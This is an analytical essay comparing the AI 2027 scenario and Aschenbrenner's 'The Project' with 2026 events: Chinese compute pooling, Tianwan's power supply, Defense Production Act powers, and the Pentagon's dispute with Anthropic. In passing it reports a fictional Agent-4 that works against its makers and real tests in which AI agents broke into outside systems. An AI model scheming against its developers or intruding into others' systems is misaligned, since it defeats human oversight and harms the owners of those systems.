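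*AI 2027* has also drawn the opposite criticism, that it underrates Chinese hardware. The forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* objects that Dean's section on chip production "basically completely ignores China". It argues that systems like Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins many chips with very fast connections, could in principle rival Nvidia's within one to three years, if cost is no object and everything works.

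The objection is fair to the section it targets, which concentrates on Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. But the story includes Chinese production elsewhere, with Huawei providing more than half of the compute China adds in the year to mid-2026. CloudMatrix's better connections would help DeepCent use many weaker chips together, which matters for a pooled project, but they wouldn't increase the number of chips Huawei can make, so they wouldn't fix the shortage.

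### Power at Tianwan

*AI 2027* calls Tianwan the largest nuclear power plant in the world, which was not yet true in mid-2026. Energy Magazine's *Top 10* (2025) ranked it fifth, with six reactors and a capacity of 6.6 GW. A seventh reactor entered commercial operation on 1 December 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Seventh unit at Tianwan site commissioned*, 2026), bringing the total to 7.8 GW (Enerdata, *China commissions 1.2 GW Tianwan 7 nuclear reactor*, 2026).

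Tianwan will become the largest plant, at more than 9 GW, when its eighth reactor starts, which its operator expects in 2027. Unit 7 took about 11 months from the end of hot testing, which simulates normal operating temperatures and pressures, to commercial operation. Unit 8 had finished the same tests by the beginning of December 2026. At a similar pace, it could enter service as late as autumn 2027, by which time the zone in the scenario already needs 4 GW.

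Seven reactors would still be enough to power the zone, which uses 2 GW in February 2027, about a quarter of the plant's present capacity, and 4 GW in August, about half. Running at 4 GW for a year would take 35 TWh, half of what all eight reactors should generate in that time. Based on the operator's comparison of the plant's output with household demand, nearly 10 million Chinese households use that much electricity in a year. Tianwan currently supplies the East China grid, so another source would have to replace the electricity diverted to the zone.

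The story's power figures may be too low for Chinese chips. They work out at 1 kW per H100e in February and 0.8 kW in August. Dean's forecast gives a world average of about 0.73 kW at the end of 2026 and 0.62 kW a year later, so the zone's hardware in the story is only moderately less efficient than average. But the ownership data discussed earlier imply that China's chips currently need about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as everyone else's. At that ratio, 5 million H100e would need roughly 8–9 GW, the plant's entire output.

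The zone could avoid some of this by taking the smuggled Nvidia chips, which are much more efficient than Huawei's. A national project would have first claim on them. But if the zone relied mainly on domestic chips, a 4 GW supply would support only about half of the compute it has in the scenario.

In mid-2026, the zone in AI 2027 already has enough power for the largest single-site cluster in the world, but it is at least a year away from having the chips to use it. One or two American companies still have larger clusters spread over several sites. It is plausible that the power would be ready before the chips. The reactors already exist and can keep supplying the grid until the chips arrive, so preparing the site early would waste little electricity. The government would still have to build the data centre, cooling and electrical connections.

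Real Chinese projects face the same imbalance between power and chips. Z.ai, one of the country's leading AI developers, has a 1 GW data centre for Chinese chips. According to Tom's Hardware, China can build a site of that size much faster than it can produce the chips to fill it. Huawei's entire 2025 output was at most about 400,000 H100e, which would draw only about 0.7 GW even if Chinese hardware needed as much as 1.8 kW per H100e.

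China is also interested in putting computing next to nuclear reactors, but the publicly reported project is not at Tianwan. In April 2026, China Daily (2026) described plans for a "nuclear energy plus computing power" pilot zone at Changjiang, on the southern island of Hainan, where a small modular reactor called Linglong One was nearing operation. The company exploring the idea presents small reactors as a way to supply power where it is needed for computing. Its proposed zone is a zero-carbon industrial park and has little in common with a guarded national laboratory.

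### How China organised its compute in 2026

In early December 2026, China's leading AI developers were still separate companies competing for chips and investors. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after launching its Kimi K3 model, to keep its compute for existing ones. Meanwhile, its rival Z.ai was opening its own site. In a collective like DeepCent's, a shortage at one company would be a reason to use the other's chips.

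Their finances also make a merger seem less likely. Z.ai has listed its shares in Hong Kong and raised billions of dollars. DeepSeek plans to file for a listing in Shanghai in late 2026 and expects trading to begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Forkast. In AI 2027, the companies are already sharing weights and dividing up tasks by late 2026. It would be odd for owners to list a company they expected the state to absorb within months, though a listing doesn't prevent nationalisation, and state-backed investors already have stakes in some of these companies.

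The earliest stage of the story's plan, a private arrangement for exchanging research ideas, would leave little public trace. Diverting more than 80% of the country's new chips to one site would be much harder to hide, because other companies would stop receiving them.

The state has taken a large role, but mainly by building infrastructure for many users. Its "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme encourages data centres in western China to serve demand in the east. ICDS (2025), an Estonian security think tank, found that the programme had added capacity, made data centres more efficient and increased their use of renewable power, despite logistical problems. The programme spreads data centres among several regions, which is close to the opposite of putting them all in one zone.

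In April 2026, China's leaders made a national computing network one of six priority infrastructure networks, a group that also includes water, power grids and logistics. Xinhua describes a layout of eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply. Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang, for example, run data centres on local wind and solar power. *China's $295 Billion AI Bet*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a plan to invest about 2 trillion yuan over five years in a nationwide network of AI data centres.

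Xinhua says that a national platform will "centrally pool the nation's computing resources". The platform is a marketplace that connects more than 200 providers with over 10,000 business users, and each user runs its own work. In AI 2027, by contrast, pooling concentrates computing power on one project. *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026) says the long-term aim is to make using AI computing as easy as flipping a light switch for anyone.

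One example is Shenzhen's new cluster of Huawei chips, which has centralised scheduling and which officials regard as part of the national network. But DIGITIMES reports that nearly 50 companies, universities and research institutes have signed up for its second phase. The cluster already runs at 92% of capacity, so a national project would have to displace most of its users to take it over.

The network would still make later pooling easier. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (September 2026) reported that the industry ministry could now monitor computing power nationwide. A government that knows where its chips are and has software to assign work to them has already solved part of the administrative problem. The technical problem would remain, because a network built to rent capacity to thousands of customers does not automatically turn distant sites with different chips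 into one good training cluster.

China is also building larger individual sites. In March 2026, the government's annual work report called for "ultra-large" AI computing clusters, according to Global Neighbours' *China's AI boom is rewiring its power grid*, and the state-owned operator China Mobile is building gigawatt-scale parks. These projects put more chips in one place, but control over the chips remains divided.

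### Would China's leaders react as the story assumes?

The most doubtful part of the Chinese storyline is its trigger. *China's AI takes off* (2026), a background brief published at the National University of Singapore, describes a policy of using AI throughout the economy. According to the brief, China's leaders want AI to raise productivity while growth slows, strengthen digital government and national security, and support development more broadly. They increasingly treat AI as general-purpose infrastructure.

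A government with those priorities has good reason to leave chips where they are. Taking 75% or 90% of the national stock for one research project would deprive factories, government offices and internet companies of the systems the policy is meant to spread. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge these competing uses when they limit the initial share to 50%, but they assume that the leaders have decided to override most of them by August 2027.

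That would make sense if the leaders believed that a lead of a few months in AI could decide the balance of military power. But in the story they clearly reach this conclusion only in August 2027, when AI systems are already doing most AI research. They begin to nationalise the industry a year earlier, when AI is useful but far from decisive, so the hawks' arguments must be the main reason for the policy in that first year.

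The events of 2026 support part of the assumption. As in the story, chips are scarce and the state has committed to a major expansion of computing. But the state has responded to the scarcity by building shared capacity, and the companies have stayed independent. Strong government support for AI therefore doesn't necessarily lead to pooling computing power under one developer.

It is too early to rule out a later move. On the measures that Lifland and Kokotajlo tracked, AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, a figure they later raised to 75%. At those rates, events that the scenario places in July 2026 would occur between about December 2026 and March 2027, counting from its publication in April 2025. This adjustment is only suggestive, since a political decision need not keep pace with AI benchmarks.

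A delay would affect the zone more than it would affect pooling itself. Suppose China's stock reached 11 million H100e in December 2027, and the zone received 90% of new chips from the day the government created it. If the government created the zone in February 2027, when China had 5 million H100e, it would hold about 49% of the stock by December. If it did so in August, when China had 7 million, the zone would hold about 33%. The government could still take control of the remaining chips at their existing sites within months, but it would have to secure many data centres instead of one.

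## The American case in AI 2027: rival companies merged under the Defense Production Act

In *AI 2027*, China begins to pool its compute in mid-2026, but the American government lets American companies keep competing for more than a year after that. Officials discuss nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027, and in August they plan how to give it other companies' data centres. The President acts on that plan in November, but only in the ending where OpenBrain has given up its lead to make its AI safer.

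### From a memo to a contingency plan

The government first gains formal power over OpenBrain in late 2026, when the Department of Defense contracts the company for cyber operations, data analysis and research. The contract has a DX rating, the higher of two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, so the Act already applies to OpenBrain, in its mildest form, a year before the merger.

In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2, which is only slightly worse than the best human hackers and can run as thousands of copies. A staffer drafts a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalising the company. The President's advisers from the technology industry argue that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. After China steals Agent-2, his only further domestic step is to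 add military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team.

By July the other American companies have AIs nearly as capable as the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. They lobby for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but the President supports OpenBrain.

In August, when AI systems dominate AI research, defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent defenceless. They draw up plans in case America's lead comes under threat. One is to use the DPA to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%. According to a footnote, resistance from the companies' chief executives would make this "a huge political and legal nightmare", although the government might be able to buy them off. The final option is a military attack on Chinese data centres.

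By this point, American officials believe that AI could decide the balance of military power but still leave the country's compute divided. OpenBrain is two months ahead of DeepCent, and its AI R&D progress multiplier is 25, compared with DeepCent's 10. Officials would pool compute only if they were about to lose that lead.

### Why only one ending uses the plan

The two endings split in October over whether to keep using Agent-4, which seems to be working against its makers. In the race ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. DeepCent falls from two months behind to three by November, and the President rejects China's offer of a pause because America is winning. The government never uses its Defense Production Act plan because the American lead is not in danger.

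In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 for the slowdown. OpenBrain eventually shuts down Agent-4 and spends October training Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read. Agent-4 could make algorithmic progress 70 times faster, but Safer-1 makes it only 20 times faster. DeepCent doesn't slow down, and it is catching up when the President arranges the merger in November. By December, the two projects have AIs of similar capability.

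Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, following their forecasting method without aiming for a particular outcome, and it has no American merger. They then added the slowdown ending, in which the merger happens, to show a more hopeful result from roughly the same premises. The contingency plan appears in the part of the story that both endings share, so it deserves more weight as a forecast than the merger does.

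### The terms of the merger

The August plan would take data centres from the companies, whereas the November merger is a deal the President negotiates with the leaders of the other AGI companies. These leaders want to keep their power and have less faith in OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain does. They agree to support a "soft nationalization" in return for concessions, including a place in the project.

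The President then uses the DPA to close the AGI projects of the five leading competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The competitors' leaders accept token payments and don't sue. They and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure that balances the chief executives against government officials, with the President in overall charge.

The enlarged oversight committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials. It must approve any change to the document that sets out how OpenBrain's AIs should behave. Members can read the records of one another's conversations with the AIs, which makes it harder for anyone to get secret help in a power struggle. A company that is falling behind might gain more from a seat on this committee than from staying independent.

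The sellers receive only token payments for 30% of the world's compute, or about 30 million H100e by the end of 2027. At the $15,000 per H100e that Dean expects for that year, the chips and their running costs would come to about $450 billion, more than three times the leading company's forecast annual revenue. The sellers could reasonably ask for much more, since compute is what limits progress towards superintelligence.

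OpenBrain might be able to pay in shares. AI 2027 values the company at $10 trillion by February 2028, so $450 billion would be 4.5% of it. Paying in shares would also make the deal easier to defend to the sellers' shareholders, because they gain nothing from their chief executive's seat on a committee.

Some of the chips belong to companies that may not be part of the negotiation. Anthropic, for example, rents much of its compute from Amazon. Even if its leaders agreed to close their AGI project, OpenBrain would still need Amazon to transfer the lease, and Amazon would have little reason to accept a nominal rent.

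### Where the extra 30 points would come from

In AI 2027, American companies have about 70% of the world's compute. The merger leaves out chips that make up 20% of the world's compute, because they are in small clusters, do critical work or are too hard to secure. OpenBrain's share of American compute rises from 29% to 71%, close to DeepCent's share of China's compute, which is about 75%.

By December, both projects operate at security levels 4 to 5 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, meaning they can resist attacks by other states. The trailing companies have adopted some of OpenBrain's security measures since May, but their data centres would still need to reach that standard within weeks.

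Dean's forecast of who will use the world's compute in December 2027 can be used to check the 50% figure. The forecast gives Google 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta 6%, a total of 45%. To gain 30 percentage points, OpenBrain would need two thirds of these four companies' compute. This calculation is not in either source. It is uncertain because the forecast's figure for xAI should probably be 9%, and because the story has five trailing companies while the forecast lists only four.

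| Companies that sell compute | Their share of world compute | Part OpenBrain would need |
|---|---|---|
| Four rivals, with Dean's listed shares | 45% | 67% |
| Four rivals, with xAI at 9% | 42% | 71% |
| Four rivals, with xAI at 9%, plus all other US users | 53% | 57% |

The last row is an upper limit, because no fifth company would have all the remaining compute. The answer is more than half in every case, which is consistent with the story, in which OpenBrain gets "most" of its rivals' compute.

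Two thirds is also plausible if the companies keep serving customers. Dean estimates that the leading developer uses 28–33% of its compute for paying customers between 2024 and 2026. If its rivals still used a similar share for customers in late 2027, they could sell the rest of their compute and keep their products running.

The plan depends heavily on Google's participation. The other three named companies have at most 29% of the world's compute, so without Google, OpenBrain would fall just short of 50% even if it took every chip they use. If they sold two thirds of their compute, OpenBrain would reach only 39%. A refusal by Meta would matter much less, since OpenBrain could still reach 50% by taking 77% of the other three companies' compute.

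The companies also use different chips, which makes their compute harder to pool. Google designs its own, called TPUs, while xAI has bought almost entirely from Nvidia, and Anthropic uses many of Amazon's Trainium chips. *AI 2027* treats mixed hardware as a handicap for DeepCent until a stolen model helps to fix it, but doesn't mention the problem in its account of the American merger. OpenBrain's AIs could presumably solve it as well, but 50% of the world's compute may not immediately be 2.5 times as useful to OpenBrain as its original 20%.

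If the merger did deliver the full 2.5-fold increase, it would save about nine months of compute growth, since Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. The Act now has three parts (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Title I lets the President require companies to accept government contracts and fulfill them before other orders. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII includes powers to make voluntary agreements with industry and to set up a pool of executives whom the government can call into service.

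None of these is a general power to confiscate property. Title II of the original Act granted one, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority.

Title I of the Act is probably the best legal basis for the story's plan. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains that agencies regularly use it to move their orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Its more drastic powers allow the President to force a company to accept new work and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence.

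A data centre is a facility, so the government could argue that the wording covers it. But the allocation power is largely untested. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, who says the government has barely used it since.

Rozenshtein is writing about access to an AI model, not the transfer of data centres, but much of his analysis depends on whether the government is asking for something the company already supplies, and that question also applies to compute. Amazon and Google already rent out chips, so an order to serve OpenBrain first would look fairly ordinary. A company that keeps its chips for its own use could object that it doesn't offer such a service. The regulations let companies reject orders for services they don't perform, unless the Commerce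 Department directs otherwise.

Closing a company's AGI project and making it sell its chips to a competitor would go much further. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are sceptical when the government claims vast powers from ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The government could answer that Congress wrote the DPA specifically to let presidents direct industry. That argument is strongest for priority orders and weakens the less a demand resembles one.

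According to the Congressional Research Service, Title I also requires the President to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without significant disruption and hardship in the civilian market. In the story's late 2027, a shortage of compute for experiments is holding back OpenBrain's research, so at least scarcity would be easy to show.

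Buying the compute under Title III would be harder. Purchases above $50 million to address an industrial shortfall normally need an act of Congress, and the compute in the story is worth about 9,000 times that. By October 2027 many legislators in the story want to stop AI altogether, so they would be unlikely to approve the purchase.

OpenBrain's DX-rated contract suggests a less drastic route that the story doesn't use. A company with a rated contract generally passes the rating on to its suppliers, so OpenBrain could order computing power from the cloud companies, which would have to serve it before their other customers. That would pool much of the country's rented compute without transferring ownership or closing any company. It would work less well for chips that Google, Meta and xAI keep for their own use.

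### Whether the Act would be available in 2027

Most DPA powers expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed in autumn 2025. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones during that gap.

The powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A draft stopgap spending law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension, and the President signed the stopgap in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In October the administration was planning to use DPA funding to increase fuel production, as CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. The stopgap funds the government until 11 December, and other extensions in the draft end that day, so the DPA may need another renewal within days.

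A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but let the President use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

These limits wouldn't rule out the story's merger, because the President could declare a national emergency over the AI race. But he would have to declare it publicly, so a secret plan to protect the American lead would become known before OpenBrain received any chips.

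### Why the story needs the companies to agree

Because refusing a DPA order can bring criminal penalties, a company that opposed one would probably comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend it. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes do this within days. The government might eventually win the case but still lose the benefit of pooling, because with Safer-1's progress multiplier at 20, even a short suspension would mean substantial lost progress.

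Most of this risk goes away if the companies' leaders consent. Without a lawsuit, judges may never have to decide whether the DPA covers the transfer, and the low price doesn't lead to a long dispute over compensation. The companies' engineers can also help OpenBrain take over unfamiliar data centres, which a court order could not make them do well.

The threat of compulsion could still help produce that consent. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's observation that the mere availability of a legal power can give the government enough leverage to get its way through consultation. A chief executive who expected to lose the company's chips anyway might settle for a place in the merged project. The story's weakness is that five rivals must all agree within about a month, and a refusal by Google alone would spoil the plan.

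### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

Anthropic faced such a threat in February 2026, in a dispute with the Pentagon. Its contract barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the new terms by that Friday or face an order under the DPA. The next day Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim criticised the threat. Warren said Congress didn't intend the Act to help the administration "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). That Friday, Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described the risk of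 a "massive legal fight" with a company worth $380 billion.

Anthropic didn't give in. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its tools, as Business Today reported in *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026). The administration apparently dropped the DPA threat, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic would keep serving the military during a six-month transition. The company promised to challenge any such designation in court, according to Lawfare.

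The episode makes the government's use of the DPA against AI companies in *AI 2027* more believable. A cabinet secretary threatened an American AI company with the act 21 months before the date of the scenario's merger, over a much smaller issue than losing a race with China.

The dispute between Hegseth and Anthropic also casts doubt on whether the companies would consent to a merger. Hegseth wanted different conditions for using a model that Anthropic already supplied, and the company refused. The company leaders in AI 2027 agree to much more, giving up their AGI projects and most of their compute. However, they receive a share in governing the merged project, whereas Hegseth threatened Anthropic and offered it no comparable role.

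The government could also do without Anthropic. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work. In November 2027 the government would need the chips of nearly all the large companies, so it would have more reason to use the DPA, and each company would have more bargaining power.

### Government and compute in 2026

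The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, left those companies separate. The closest parallel in AI 2027 comes in February 2027, when the President asks OpenBrain to do more on security but doesn't take control of any company's chips. The two situations differ greatly because the government in the story already relies on one favoured company, while the real one deals with several.

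OpenAI has asked for a different kind of government compute, a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and staff under government control. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), called this "strategic compute" in a May 2026 letter to congressional leaders and compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. An existing example is the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers ran OpenAI's o3 model for national security work.

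This is a company's request, not official policy, for a reserve to run finished models for government users. Developers would keep their own chips and continue to compete. A reserve could make a merger less necessary, because agencies could use the best models without controlling the companies that train them. It would do little to help one project train better models faster, which is the purpose of the merger in the story.

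The sums are also far smaller. Lehane cites a news report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI. If the agencies spent all of it on compute at the $20,000 per H100e that Dean expected for 2026, they would get 450,000 H100e, about 1% of the world's forecast stock at the end of that year. OpenBrain gains nearly 70 times as much compute in the merger.

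## Aschenbrenner's "The Project": a government AGI effort forecast in 2024

In June 2024, ten months before *AI 2027* came out, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of building AGI. He made the prediction in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects the government to step in before AI systems take over AI research, whereas the American merger in *AI 2027* happens afterward. He explains in detail why the government would act but says little about how much compute it would gather.

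### Dates and triggers

Aschenbrenner mainly predicts that a government project will happen, though he also argues that it is the only sane option.

| Date | What Aschenbrenner expects |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | AI solves problems better than people with PhDs and earns large technology companies over $100 billion a year |
| 2026–27 | The mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI |
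| Late 2026 to 2028 | The project gets under way |
| 2027–28 | AI agents begin to automate software engineering and other office work widely |
| 2028–29 | AI systems rapidly improve AI |
| 2030 | Superintelligence |

Several developments together set off the project. Leading scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close. The first terrifying demonstrations of AI occur, perhaps with AI helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems on its own. China probably starts a large effort too. Americans also discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading AI companies. Aschenbrenner thinks this discovery is fairly likely to be a major factor in the government's decision.

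Aschenbrenner expects officials to act late and then very quickly, as they did over Covid. In early March 2020 many still dismissed the threat, but within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. The original Manhattan Project also started slowly. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort didn't begin until December 1941.

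These precedents show that the US government can mobilise quickly, but in both cases it was responding to a visible emergency. Covid patients were filling hospitals, and the United States entered the war in December 1941. Expert agreement that AGI is near may not have the same effect.

### What the project would pool

Aschenbrenner leaves the legal form open. He thinks the AI companies are more likely to work with the Pentagon, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, than to be nationalised outright. Defence contracts could set up a joint venture between the government, the AI developers and the large cloud companies. The developers might also agree to merge, more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and he suggests the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials. Unlike *AI 2027*, the chapter names no law that would compel a company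 to join.

These forms differ in whether companies pool their compute. A company with a defence contract can keep its chips and continue competing with other contractors, while a merged developer would bring its chips into a common project. Aschenbrenner counts both as versions of what he forecasts, so the forecast could come true without any pooling.

Aschenbrenner is most specific about the researchers. A core team of a few hundred would move to a secure location. He discusses model weights and algorithms mainly as secrets to protect from China, although a merged developer would presumably combine those too. On compute, he wants the West to "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the type of chip Nvidia makes) and to build a trillion-dollar cluster in the United States.

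The pool might also extend beyond one country. Aschenbrenner proposes an alliance like the secret wartime agreement under which Britain and the United States combined their nuclear work. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and NATO members would contribute their wider industry.

Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate what fraction of American or allied compute the project would control, how many existing data centres it would take over, or how much compute would remain for paying customers. He also doesn't estimate how much faster a merged project would progress than its members would separately. He expects the companies to return to developing civilian uses after the most dangerous period.

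Most of the project's compute would have to come from new construction. A trillion dollars would buy about 67 million H100e at the $15,000 each that Dean expects for 2027. Aschenbrenner expects the cluster to need 100 GW, enough for about 160 million H100e at the efficiency Dean forecasts for the end of 2027. Dean expects the whole world to have 100 million H100e by then, 60 million of them made that year.

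Even the smaller cluster would therefore need more than a year of the world's production. A government in a hurry would have to take chips that other buyers had ordered, much as China fills its development zone in *AI 2027* with new deliveries.

### China's response and the lead to protect

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the advances that alarm Washington to alarm Beijing too. China would then try to build more compute than the United States and steal American algorithms.

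Aschenbrenner thinks China could make good enough chips with its existing technology, at two to three times the cost for the same performance. Electricity would be the main constraint on the largest clusters, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. In 2026, however, China had power available sooner than the chips to use it. He doesn't say whether China would merge its AI companies or how it would divide its chips among them.

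He considers theft the larger danger. He expects American algorithms to become so much better within a few years that they are worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. If China stole them, that advantage would disappear. If it stole the weights of an AI that could do AI research, it could start its own takeoff immediately.

By comparison, the merger in *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain 2.5 times as much compute. If Aschenbrenner is right about algorithms, preventing their theft would protect a much larger advantage than pooling compute could add. That helps explain why he writes much more about guarding the project than about its share of the nation's chips.

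Aschenbrenner wants to protect a lead of about two years. That would let developers pause for six months at a critical point, or use a large fraction of their compute to make their systems safer. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's lead in August 2027 is only two months, which would leave no room for either.

Pooling could provide compute for safety work. A developer whose compute grew 2.5-fold could use 60% of the new total for safety and still have as much as before for everything else. But it would gain nothing if its competitors obtained the same algorithms and didn't use compute for safety.

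Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win. China would give up its own superintelligence project in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

### The Commission's recommendation

Five months after Aschenbrenner published his essays, the idea of a government project reached Congress. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations. A "Manhattan Project-like program" was the first of the ten that the Commission considered most important. All 12 members voted for the report.

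The Commission defined AGI as AI that at least matches people in every area of thought, but added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second condition is close to what other forecasters call superintelligence.

Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give items in the AI industry a DX rating, the same priority status that OpenBrain's contract has in *AI 2027*. The recommendation includes no budget or target for compute and no merger of the companies.

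Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry.

A DX rating could still concentrate compute if only one developer had it. If all the leading developers had it, they would get priority over other customers but not over one another.

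By December 2026 the United States had no such programme. Congress was busy with budget legislation in early 2025, and the Commission moved on to other technologies. Its 2025 report called for a large quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's effort to control AI technology from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes two AI measures. One is security checks on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The other is a new export condition under which sellers of advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sales don't use manufacturing capacity the United States needs. This condition would help keep compute in American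 hands but wouldn't determine which project gets it.

The executive branch adopted the Manhattan Project comparison. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In November, President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme for using AI in science. It pools the Energy Department's supercomputers, federal research data and AI tools in one platform, and applies them to at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and chipmaking. Companies can contribute computing through partnerships, but the executive order that created the mission doesn't merge them or direct how they use their chips. The mission also depends on money that Congress has already made available.

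### Is a government project likely?

Even someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view of how powerful AI will be can doubt that the government will take over its development. Modern armies can't fight without electricity, steel or computers, yet private companies supply most of these, and the government is only one of their customers. The government protects a stealth bomber by guarding the designs and the last stages of production, while much of the supply chain stays open.

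Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controls so much of their production. Whether AGI would be similar depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into something militarily decisive. If that work requires secret data, special tools and military expertise, the government can guard those and buy the model like any other supply. But if a finished model can do almost any task on request, the government would have to guard the model itself.

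A good reply to the comparison with electricity is that training a general model takes an enormous cluster, which makes it the step a rival would find hardest to copy. The tools that turn the model into a useful product are often cheap, and a few engineers can build them in months. A rival that stole the weights could skip the training, so the government has a strong reason to protect the weights. But it could do so without owning the companies, for instance by providing security in return for a say in important decisions.

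Timing is a more serious difficulty, because the AI that convinces officials to act may already be able to speed up AI research. By then several companies could have the compute and methods to build something similar, and the government would have to organise a merger during a takeoff.

A government would have more time to act if AI could do many ordinary jobs for several years before it could do research. Suppose the first AI able to do those jobs cost $100 billion to train, and one able to do research needed at least 100 times as much compute. Governments would see the economic effects of the first system and could take control of the largest stocks of chips before anyone trained the second. If a $3 billion training run were enough for either system, governments would have far too many possible developers to control.

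A long gap seems unlikely, because an AI that can carry out long projects in other fields should also be useful for AI research. In support of this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times faster by November 2026, before the government had begun to merge any companies. Three other developers also had at least a million H100e each by the end of 2025.

If officials stepped in late, they might still take control of the leading developer within days by offering it help or threatening it, but this would bring in no compute from its competitors. Aschenbrenner acknowledges the problem. He leaves open when the government will intervene and says it will need a couple of years to improve security and build a working merged organisation.

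Government control may also not spread power as widely as Aschenbrenner hopes. He argues that superintelligence needs a military-style chain of command because no chief executive should control it alone. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that American presidents have sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and that many Americans are uncomfortable with this. A project run the same way could leave the final decision with one person.

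### The forecast and the events of 2026

Some of the alarm that Aschenbrenner predicted for 2026 and 2027 had arrived by autumn 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents broke into outside systems, including government websites, during tests. Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

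Washington's reaction was mixed. President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September, then signed the voluntary accord with AI companies later that month. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. The incidents made some leading companies want to slow down, perhaps because the incidents raised doubts about whether developers could control their systems. Aschenbrenner had expected frightening demonstrations to push the government towards a race with China instead.

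Chinese espionage was also a public issue. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) describes a June hearing at which witnesses said decades of technology theft had strengthened China. Others warned against broad anti-China measures.

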